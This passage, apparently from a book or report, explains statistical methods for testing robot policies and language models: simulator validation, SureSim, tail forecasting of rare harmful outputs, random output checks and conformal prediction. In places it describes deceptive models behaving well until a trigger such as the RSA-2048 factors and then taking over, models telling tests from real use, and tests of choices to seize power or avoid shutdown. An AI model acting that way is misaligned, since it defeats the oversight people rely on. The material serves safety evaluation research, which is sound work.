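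Image editing may allow the "effectively infinite scene variations" that Choromanski and colleagues describe in the opening images, but every video still depends on the same learned model to predict what happens next.

The simulator is more reliable when it only has to find a failure. In another experiment, the team used AI to generate scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the policy moved the gripper to the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without removing a pair of scissors lying on it. The team repeated both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe way. A developer can learn from these failures without knowing how common such scenes are, because one confirmed example is enough to show that the policy has a problem.

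The example cannot show how often the problem will occur. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about driving simulators, which can generate a pedestrian stepping in front of a car without giving that event a reliable probability. If a search finds no failures, that result depends on where the testers looked.

### Agreement depends on the policies tested

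The highest published correlations are now close to 1. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on DROID, a large set of robot recordings, and compared it with RoboArena, a benchmark for which a network of evaluators tests policies on real robots. They generated 4,186 videos of up to 30 seconds from the opening images of the real tests, and had GPT-4o score each video from 0 to 5. Across eight policies, the correlation between the simulated and real scores was 0.989. The tests took the equivalent of 100 hours on one high-end chip.

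Some of that agreement comes from the scoring. GPT-4o gave partial credit when the video model broke down after the robot had made progress. When Jeon and colleagues counted only complete successes, the correlation was 0.901. When they replaced GPT-4o with another AI judge, the correlation for the 0-to-5 scores was 0.944. They checked about 100 videos by hand and found that GPT-4o's scores were about one point too high on average. It sometimes reported a success when almost nothing in the scene had changed. As in the Veo study, a simulator can rank policies well while getting their absolute performance wrong.

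Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening pictures to resemble places where tests would be difficult, including a mine tunnel, a nuclear facility and a spacecraft. The simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena results, which they take as a sign that the method could check robots before deployment in such places. However, they used the ordinary results because nobody had tested the policies in a real mine or spacecraft. The correlation shows that changing the scenery hardly affected the simulated ranking. If dust and poor light would change the ranking in a real mine, an accurate simulator should have produced a lower correlation.

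Wu and colleagues point out that agreement between a simulator and reality depends on the policies tested, which limits what can be concluded from all these figures. A simulator that ranks familiar policies correctly may misjudge one that moves in new ways or exploits an error in the simulator. A policy's movements determine the situations it encounters, so a policy that behaves unlike the robots in the training recordings takes the video model into situations it has learned little about. Eight policies are a small sample, and using their results to justify trusting the simulator's evaluation of a ninth assumes that the ninth resembles them.

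Developers can unintentionally make this problem worse by choosing the policy that scores highest in the simulator. Suppose they have 100 versions of a policy, each with a real success rate of 70%, and the simulator's estimates are right on average but have a random error for each version, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest simulated score will be about 82% on average, but the version that gets it still succeeds only 70% of the time. Its score is too high because the developers picked the version with the largest error in the upward direction.

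Training a policy inside the simulator is riskier still. Suppose the video model often shows a slipping cup as firmly held. A policy trained on those videos is rewarded for loose grips, so it learns to use them, and the real robot drops cups. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. Wu and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to update the simulator with data from the policy as it changes, because a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations that the changed policy reaches.

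The published correlations do not test this danger, because neither study included a policy that had learned to exploit the simulator. The Veo policies had learned from demonstrations on real robots, and the eight policies in the RoboWorld study were public before that simulator was.

Shared training data also weakens simulated tests. Wang and colleagues argue that a simulated test is good evidence only if the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. If a company trains the policy and the simulator on recordings from the same robots, and nobody spilled water in those recordings, the policy may handle water badly and the simulator may fail to reveal it. This is another common-cause failure, like that of the three Waymo cars that drove into the same construction zone, but here one gap in the data affects both the robot and its test.

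Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* proposes that whoever deploys a robot should first use real-world evidence to show that the simulator is valid for the intended use. It argues that a developer who cannot do this "has substituted an assumption for evidence". The proposal leaves open how many real trials are needed and what to do with them.

### Correcting the simulator with real trials

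Two months before the Veo study, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had proposed an answer called SureSim in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. SureSim treats the simulator as a biased source of information and uses a small number of real trials to measure the bias. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining many easily made predictions with a few reliable measurements. Astronomers, for example, can have a computer classify many galaxies, then correct the resulting counts using a smaller set classified by eye.

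The engineers first choose a distribution of environments, such as the objects a robot might have to pick up and the places where they might lie. They draw a large number of environments from it at random, rebuild each one in the simulator and run the policy there. They then pick some of those environments at random and run the policy in them on the real robot as well. For these, they have both a simulated score f and a real score Y. With n paired environments and N that are only simulated, the estimate of the real average is

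estimate = (1/n) × Σ (Y − f) + (1/(n + N)) × Σ f.

The first sum runs over the n paired environments and the second over all n + N. The first term, called the rectifier, is the average amount by which the real score exceeds the simulated one.

Suppose engineers sample 1,000 objects, and in the simulator the robot picks up 800 of them (80%). They also test the real robot on 50 of these objects. It picks up 35 (70%), while in the simulator it had picked up 42 of the same 50 (84%). The rectifier is 0.70 − 0.84 = −0.14, and the estimate is 0.80 − 0.14 = 0.66.

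This is lower than the 70% that the real trials alone would suggest, because SureSim corrects for the difficulty of the objects used in those trials. The engineers seem to have drawn slightly easy ones, since the simulated success rate was 84% on those 50 objects and 80% on the full thousand.

The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, because any bias that raises the simulated scores also lowers the rectifier by the same amount. For example, if the simulator is useless and the robot succeeds in every simulated trial, the simulated average is 1 and the rectifier is 0.70 − 1 = −0.30. The estimate is then 0.70, the same as the result of the real trials.

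A good simulator makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that in the example only the simulated robot succeeded on eight of the 50 objects, only the real robot succeeded on one, and the two agreed on the rest. The variance of the difference Y − f is then 0.16, compared with 0.21 for the real scores alone. The standard error of the estimate is about 5.7 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for 50 real trials without a simulator. Matching that precision with real trials alone would take about 64 trials, so the simulator saves roughly 14, or 22%.

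The simulator helps only if the differences between simulated and real scores vary less than the real scores themselves. If the simulated and real results were unrelated, the variance of the difference would rise to about 0.34, and the engineers would do better to ignore the simulator.

### What SureSim saved, and when it did not help

Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a robot arm and about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They used a physics simulator instead of a video model, and made a digital copy of each object from a single photograph. One of the two policies they tested had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it worked with other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy that they had trained further on seven objects. They gave partial credit, such as half a point when the robot grasped an object but didn't complete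 the task.

| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | about −0.05 | none |

For the tomato policy, 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulations gave a 90% confidence interval 0.16 wide on average, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. More simulations could not have narrowed the interval much further. When Badithela and colleagues increased the number of simulations to 50,000 in a test with π0, the width levelled off, because after a certain point almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of real trials.

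The tests in the last two rows of the table use the same policy, robot and simulator, and differ only in that the last test leaves out one starting position. That position was harder than the others, both in reality and in the simulator, so when it was included, the simulator could predict a good part of the variation in the real scores. From the three easier positions, the robot did well with most objects, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. In the last test, none of the SureSim methods did better than real trials alone.

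So the correlation depended on both the range of test conditions and the quality of the simulator. The same may be true of RoboWorld's 0.989, since eight policies are easier to rank when some are much better than others. A simulator would probably be less helpful to a developer choosing between two good policies.

SureSim also offers some protection against a policy that exploits its simulator. If the policy succeeds in the simulator through tricks that fail on the real robot, the paired trials will pair simulated successes with real failures, and the rectifier will lower the estimate. However, the engineers have to repeat the real trials for each new policy, and a trick that matters in only 1 in 1,000 environments will probably not show up in 60 trials.

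### "No assumptions" about outcomes, and one about environments

Badithela and colleagues write that they make no assumptions about the distribution of real outcomes "beyond measurability and the boundedness" of the score. Measurability is a technical condition that any practical score meets. Boundedness means the score has a known minimum and maximum, here 0 and 1. The outcomes need not follow a bell curve or any other shape, and the confidence interval is valid for any number of trials, even a small one.

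But their theorem also requires the environments to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, which the engineers chose at the start. SureSim is therefore distribution-free in the first of the three senses described earlier, meaning that the distribution can have any shape as long as it stays the same. The engineers don't need to know anything about how the robot's scores vary, but they need a way to draw kitchens, objects and positions at random from the population they care about, which may be much harder.

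Badithela and colleagues' own experiment shows how hard this is. Ideally, they explain, they would have drawn both the paired and the simulated-only objects from one collection of thousands of real objects with matching digital models, but no such collection exists. Instead, they treated their 120 paired objects as an approximation of the real world and took more than 2,100 additional simulated objects from a separate digital library, after removing those with no real counterpart in category or shape. The paired and simulated-only objects therefore came from different sources.

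In the earlier example, suppose the 950 objects that the engineers only simulated came from a library of unusually easy shapes, and the simulated robot picked up 90% of them instead of about 80%. The average over all 1,000 would rise to about 0.90, the rectifier would still be −0.14, and the estimate would be 76% instead of 66%. The rectifier measures how the simulator differs from reality on the same objects, so it cannot detect that the other objects come from a different population. The confidence interval would also move up, and nothing in it would indicate the error.

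Deployment raises the same difficulty. A robot in one family's kitchen handles the same few mugs every day, often wet, and some families own mostly cast-iron pans. SureSim's interval describes average performance over the chosen distribution, and the robot's average performance in a particular kitchen may be quite different. Where records of real use exist, drawing the tests from them would help. SureSim also does nothing after deployment, so correcting a wrong world model then takes a different method.

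### Why the score needs a minimum and a maximum

A distribution-free interval for an average can be useful only if the score is bounded. Suppose the engineers measure the cost of the damage a robot causes, with no upper limit, and 60 trials cause no damage. The robot might still have a 1 in 10,000 chance per trial of starting a fire that costs $10 million. That risk alone would make the average cost $1,000 per trial, yet the chance of seeing no fire in 60 trials would be 99.4%. If the fire cost $10 billion, the average would be $1 million, and the chance of seeing no fire would still be 99.4%.

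Adding a very rare event with the right cost can change the average of any cost distribution to any target number. If the event is rare enough, the trials will almost certainly miss it, and the engineers will see the same data as before. A method that is valid for every distribution has to allow for this possibility, so its interval must usually include the target, whatever number was chosen.

Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, prove a similar result for the average outcome given a set of known features, such as the average damage for a particular type of object. If a method's interval contains the true average at least 90% of the time for every possible distribution of unbounded outcomes, it also contains each other number at least 90% of the time, so its expected width is infinite.

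When scores range from 0 to 1, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can change the average by at most 0.0001. This is why Badithela and colleagues can give a useful interval after 60 trials. However, the score does not reflect how serious a failure is. On their scale, a robot that never grasps the object scores 0, and a robot that starts a kitchen fire could not score lower.

Engineers can include severity by measuring cost up to a fixed maximum, but the interval then depends heavily on the maximum they choose. If they set it at $10 million, 60 trials without damage cannot rule out a 5% chance of the worst outcome, by the rule of three, so the 95% upper bound on the average cost is about $500,000 per trial. To lower the bound to $1,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without damage. A simulator could reduce that number only if it predicted the rare accidents correctly.

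## Forecasting rare behaviour in language models from a test sample

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also have to judge accidents too rare to show up in their tests. They may test a model on a few thousand prompts before users send it billions. The test prompts serve as a world model, because whoever chooses them makes assumptions, usually unwritten, about what users will send and how often. If the test set contains English and Spanish prompts but no Welsh ones, its support leaves out everyone who writes in Welsh.

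A small test can miss rare failures even when its mix of prompts is right. If one prompt in 100,000 makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss this 99% of the time, but a billion prompts will include about 10,000 that trigger it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed a way to forecast such failures from a test in which none occurred. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

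### Measuring near misses

A conventional test records one answer to each prompt and marks it harmful or harmless. But a language model usually picks its words at random, using probabilities it calculates, so a prompt that gets a refusal 999 times may get harmful instructions the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Testers can use it to see which prompts were close to producing a harmful answer even though the recorded answer was harmless.

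A question that a model answers safely in one test will often get a harmful answer if it is asked many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

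If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous. More often, a few prompts account for much of the risk, so Jones and colleagues focus on the largest probabilities.

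### Why the largest scores fall on a line

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws tends towards a bell curve, almost whatever distribution the draws come from. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, has a similar result for the largest draw. If its distribution settles into a stable shape after rescaling, that shape belongs to one of three families. One describes quantities with a hard upper limit, another describes very heavy tails, and the third, the Gumbel family, which Jones and colleagues use, describes tails that thin out roughly exponentially. The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that methods based on this theory use only a small number of the largest observations because only those are relevant for extrapolation.

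Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score can grow without limit while p stays below 1, so extending a line never produces an impossible probability. They then assume that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution. If its location is μ and its scale is β, the share of scores above x is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)).

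For large x, the inner exponential is a tiny number ε, so 1 − e^(−ε) ≈ ε. Taking logarithms gives ln S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x.

To make a forecast, the researchers rank their test prompts by score. In a test of 1,000 prompts, they treat the highest score as one that about 1 prompt in 1,000 reaches, the next as one that 2 in 1,000 reach, and so on. They plot the logarithms of these shares against the scores, fit a line to the top ten points, and extend it to the share they care about, such as 1 in 100,000.

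Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line on this scale is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67, then 1.78, then 1.19. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should therefore elicit a harmful answer about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer who saw no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts would learn that the riskiest prompt in a million may elicit one about 6.5% of the time.

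The theory allows three families of distributions, so the choice of Gumbel needs justification. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with training, where a model's error falls along a power law as developers use more computing power. Drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of search, so its results might improve in a similar way. The analogy gives some support, but the case for the method depends mainly on whether its forecasts are accurate.

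### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract instructions. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, because they could calculate it with a single run of the model. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for two Claude models and their base versions.

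They also looked for misaligned choices in ordinary use. Claude wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model a job such as health assistant. With each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions in which it could choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The baseline fits a normal curve to all the scores.

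| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Normal curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts that make a harmful keyword likely | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The line beats the baseline throughout, which supports the decision to use only the tail. But an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability came within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that even these errors were tiny in absolute terms. Underestimates are more dangerous than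 overestimates, and the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

In a smaller experiment, closer to what a developer wants to know, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for the key piece of information anywhere in each one. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one prompt would elicit that information in more than half of its answers.

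The longest extrapolation in the study covered about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend "seamlessly" to larger deployments, since a billion prompts are only a little further along the line on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion takes six orders of magnitude, and the trend may not stay linear beyond the range they tested.

### When users or the tail change

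The method assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when they don't, and note that attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new applications for it. Prompts in deployment may also not be independent of each other. If someone posts a working jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, thousands of people may send it the same afternoon. Those prompts would share a cause, as robotaxis' calls for help do in a blackout.

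The method also assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the riskiest test prompt. This can fail even if the distribution never changes. In the earlier example, suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 is written in a cipher, and that each of these prompts produces the behaviour half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the line still gives 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts. But about ten of those prompts will be in cipher, so the true figure is at least 50%.

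Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found this kind of error on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They also show that how the method places the top scores on the plot tends to make forecasts too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues saw few underestimates. Jones and colleagues' prompts about one substance all came from one model following one instruction, so they probably included fewer rare kinds than real users would send.

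Schwarzer and Niekum point out that normal and lognormal tails are not straight on this plot, even though their maxima tend towards a Gumbel distribution. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee a straight line at the depth where a developer is working. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail. So even if a developer confirms that the test prompts resemble real ones overall, the few prompts that determine the forecast may not.

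Checking the tail's shape directly takes a lot of data. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of answers from four open models and estimated an index of how heavy each tail was. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot had passed a standard test of fit. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes at least 1,570 observations in each tail, whereas Jones and colleagues fit their line to ten. Zhou was comparing models and did not test the forecasts. After a change of scale, the four tails were close to exponential, which mildly supports the Gumbel assumption.

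To make the forecast more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model itself. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and update the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely altered the model cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. But the training covers only the kinds of prompt that the developer can sample, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer.

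### Better samples in place of longer lines

In other work from 2026, Angell and colleagues try to observe rare failures instead of extrapolating to them. They adjust a model's internal activity to make it more likely to cause harm, sample answers from this unsafe version, and use importance weighting to estimate how often the original model would cause harm. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, so forecasters no longer have to rely on the probability of one fixed sentence.

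These estimates can also vary greatly with wording. The model Phi-4 had a 9 in 10 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question, and a 19% chance when the question was paraphrased. Two test sets containing the same questions in different words could therefore have very different tails. Angell and colleagues forecast the worst case well on unseen prompts, but they had randomly split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 questions, with 30% for the test and the rest for the "deployment". Almost every question probably had paraphrases in both sets, and the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set.

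Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, specify the distribution of prompts explicitly. Their method, RareTrap, turns random numbers into strings of words by a fixed rule, so anyone can reproduce the distribution exactly. It then estimates the probability of a rare event in steps. If 10% of prompts produce answers above some length, 10% of those exceed a greater length, and 10% of those exceed a still greater one, the probability of exceeding the last is 1 in 1,000. The researchers estimated the chance of extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries. Random strings are nothing like what people type, and Eshra and colleagues say that their results are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". Developers can use the results to compare models fairly, but not to predict how many failures will occur in deployment.

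In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used real users' prompts instead of prompts written for testing. They took recorded ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after release, in real use. Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, and did better mainly where the rates had changed a lot.

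The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system. With a perfect copy of the live system, the shift in what users sent would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. So the assumption that next month's users resemble last month's held up fairly well for average rates between similar models. Williams and colleagues do not claim that it would hold after a sudden change in what a model can do. They also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

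Recorded conversations have another advantage, because models can sometimes tell tests from real use. GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but labelled only 5.38% of real conversations that way.

### Hubinger and Shah on where the guarantee comes from

A forecast based on the previous model's conversations still assumes that the new model's conversations will be similar. Developers can avoid this assumption by checking the new model's answers in use. In 2020, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah debated why such checks would be informative, and whether safety comes from i.i.d. data or from being able to check a model's outputs.

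Hubinger was responding to a proposal by Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, to have models predict how a person would generalise, so that less depends on how the models themselves generalise. Christiano considered this an i.i.d. problem. Hubinger agreed that i.i.d. data give a real guarantee, because the failure rate in testing limits the failure rate in use. But he doubted that anyone can have such data, since some difference between testing and use always remains, and a deceptive model could look for it. A standard example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose factors nobody is known to have found. A model could behave well until it sees the factors, which would show that it is no longer in the original tests. Testers cannot stage this because they don't know the factors either.

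Hubinger therefore proposed a different aim, which he called verifiability. People should be able to check any of the model's answers against a trusted one, and should choose at random when to check.

Shah asked how this would help against a model that predicts Covid cases accurately until someone factors RSA-2048, and then predicts a billion cases so that everyone stays at home while it takes over. Hubinger replied that people would check its predictions at random during use, so it would have much less freedom than a model whose answers they trusted because of earlier tests. Shah thought this was simply i.i.d. sampling. If people choose at random which answers to check during use, the checked and unchecked answers come from the same distribution, so the ordinary theorem extends the result from the checked answers to the unchecked ones.

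By the end, Hubinger and Shah agreed on much, including that the training data need not match real use for the guarantee to hold, as long as the checked cases do. Shah said that a match between training and checking matters for capabilities, while a match between checking and use matters for safety. They still disagreed about how people would check. Hubinger wanted to let a person accept an answer if the model's justification was convincing, even if the person hadn't worked out the right answer independently. Shah objected that this assumes people are convinced only by what is true. Hubinger shared the concern but thought such assumptions could sometimes be made to work.

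Shah seems right about the statistics, since the random draw justifies generalising from the checked answers to the rest. But a random draw is useless if the reviewers cannot recognise a bad answer, and Hubinger's emphasis on checking is more helpful for that problem. Recognising bad answers is also harder than drawing a random sample when a model knows more than its reviewers.

### What 10,000 clean checks show

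Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day, and each night a random number generator picks 10,000 of them for review. The reviewed and unreviewed answers then differ only by chance. This holds whatever users sent, even if their habits changed at noon, because the answers are picked at random. It also holds if the model can detect that it is in use, as long as it cannot predict which answers will be picked.

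If all 10,000 answers are clean, the rule of three puts the day's failure rate below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. That still allows up to 300 failures among the day's million answers. If the true rate were 1 in a million, the reviewers would see a clean sample 99% of the time. They would need about 3 million clean checks to bring the bound down to 1 in a million.

The bound also applies only to the average failure rate over all answers. If 1 answer in 1,000 concerns drug doses, the sample contains about ten of these, and ten clean answers cannot rule out a failure rate of 25% on that subject. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every failure. If they catch only half, the overall bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. Extending a clean result from Monday to Tuesday requires assuming that Tuesday will be similar, which brings back the assumption that the random draw had removed.

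Williams and colleagues reviewed about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies in this way and found no new type of misbehaviour. They assumed that their automated audit would catch any type that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new types. Under these assumptions, the result rules out new types more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies.

Random checks work best when a developer can tolerate some failures and correct the model after finding one. If reviewers check 1% of answers, the model will on average have failed 100 times by the time they catch it. That may be acceptable for rude replies or wrong opening hours. But if a single failure is irreversible, such as an agent deleting a hospital's only copy of its records, there is a 99% chance that reviewers won't check it, and if they do, the records will already be gone. Hubinger accepted that random checks give only average-case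 guarantees and that developers would still need worst-case ones. Reviewers could block every dangerous action until someone approves it, but they would then have to check all such actions instead of a sample, and recognise the bad one the first time they saw it.

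## Conformal prediction: a guarantee for any distribution that stays the same

Random checks catch errors after a model has made them. Engineers can also prepare for errors in advance by using conformal prediction, which puts a set of plausible outcomes around each forecast. They then have the system act in a way that is safe for every outcome in the set. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method from the late 1990s. It works with any predictive model, including a neural network that nobody understands. Its guarantee has much the same basis as Shah's argument for random checks, because engineers must calibrate the sets on cases from the same source as those the system will handle.

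### How 99 past errors give a 90% guarantee

Suppose a company runs self-driving electric vans, and a model forecasts how much charge each trip will use. A van that runs flat blocks the road, so the company wants an interval around each forecast that contains the true figure at least 90% of the time. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, takes four steps:

1. Train the model on one set of past trips.
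2. Take 99 other trips, the calibration set, and give each a score. Here the score is the difference between the forecast and the charge the van really used, ignoring the sign.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 2.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh).
4. For a new trip, add and subtract the threshold. If the model forecasts 12 kWh, the interval runs from 9.6 to 14.4.

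With n calibration scores and an error target of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up.

For 99 scores and a 10% target, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90.

The proof ranks the new trip's score together with the 99 calibration scores, assuming that no two of the 100 are equal. If the 100 trips are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100 (the largest). If its rank is 90 or less, at most 89 calibration scores are smaller, so the threshold is larger than the new score and the interval contains the true figure. If its rank is 91 or more, at least 90 calibration scores are smaller, so the threshold is too small and the interval misses. The interval therefore contains the true figure for 90 of the 100 equally likely ranks.

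Ties can only raise the coverage. For example, if the model were perfect, every score would be zero and no interval would miss. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target only when k is rounded up, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that the excess is at most 1/(n + 1). For 99 scores, this bound puts coverage between 90% and 91%, and coverage is exactly 90% because k needs no rounding.

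The argument holds however charge use is distributed and however poor the model is. A model that forecasts 12 kWh for every trip would still get 90% coverage, but its intervals would be very wide. The argument requires the company to keep the calibration trips out of training, since a model usually makes smaller errors on data it was trained on. The company also cannot use the same calibration trips both to choose between two models and to set the threshold, because the chosen model's errors on those trips will look too small, just as the best simulated score among many robot policies looks too high.

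The formula also limits how small the error target can be. With eight calibration trips and a 10% target, k is 9, but there are only eight scores, so the method must return an interval that contains every possible number. A target of one error in a million needs at least 999,999 calibration trips. Conformal prediction doesn't require knowing the shape of the distribution, but guaranteeing that failures are rare still takes as much data as it did for robotaxis and chatbots.

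### Two averages inside the 90%

The computer scientist Ben Recht has criticised conformal prediction for hiding two averages, which Cherian explains in *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, a reply to Recht's blog posts. One is over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, and the other is over all the cases to which it later applies the threshold.

The first average matters most when the calibration set is small. If the 99 calibration trips happen to be easy, the threshold will be too low for every later trip. If trips are i.i.d. and no scores tie, the company's coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and roughly 1 sample in 17 gives coverage below 85%. With 999 calibration trips, the standard deviation falls below 1 point.

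A company can guard against an unlucky sample by setting its threshold at a higher score. If it uses the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th, it can be at least 95% confident that the threshold will cover 90% of future trips. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this stronger guarantee needs i.i.d. data. Exchangeability is enough to guarantee average coverage over calibration sets, but it does not ensure that a large sample of scores resembles future scores.

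More calibration data does nothing about the other average, over the trips themselves. Suppose highway trips always fall within 2.4 kWh of the forecast and city trips, with their hills and traffic lights, never do. If a tenth of all trips are in the city, coverage is

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%.

The guarantee holds even though every interval for a city trip misses the true value. If the company then wins a downtown contract and half its trips are in the city, coverage drops to 50%, although the vans, the streets and the model have not changed.

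Marginal coverage is coverage averaged over all cases, and conditional coverage is coverage given the features of a particular case. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) give a medical example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor's predictions about a drug could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, so high marginal coverage would not help a young patient.

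If the company can name a few groups in advance, it can fix this by calculating a separate threshold for each, in this case highway and city trips. If 9 of the 99 calibration trips were in the city, the city threshold is the largest of those nine scores, and the intervals cover at least 90% of city trips and at least 90% of highway trips. This also solves the problem of the downtown contract, because coverage is then at least 90% for any mix of the two groups. But a group needs at least nine calibration trips to get a finite interval at 90% coverage, so the company will need more data if it also wants to separate wet days from dry ones.

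The company could also choose a better score, such as each error divided by the model's estimate of the trip's uncertainty. This would give wider intervals in the city if those estimates are reasonably accurate. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. The marginal guarantee holds for any score, but how evenly the intervals' misses are spread across trips depends on the score.

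### Why no method can cover every input

The company might want 90% coverage for every individual trip, given its exact route, load and temperature. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for all distributions. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues state the result for a method that gives coverage of at least 1 − α at every input, whatever the distribution. Under any distribution in which no exact input has a positive probability, as when temperature varies continuously, that method's set at any given input contains any given outcome with probability at least 1 − α.

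So the interval for a van trip would have to contain 12 kWh at least 90% of the time, and the same would be true of a million kWh. Its expected length would be infinite. A company could do just as well without data or a model by returning all possible numbers 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%.

The proof compares the real world with a second world, and we cannot tell from the data which one we are in. In the second world, each trip has a one-in-a-billion chance of having some exact set of conditions x and using an absurd amount of energy, such as a million kWh. Otherwise, it is an ordinary trip. Ordinary trips never have exactly the conditions x, so every trip in the second world that does have them uses a million kWh. A method that works for every distribution must work there too, so its interval at x must contain a million kWh at least 90% of the time.

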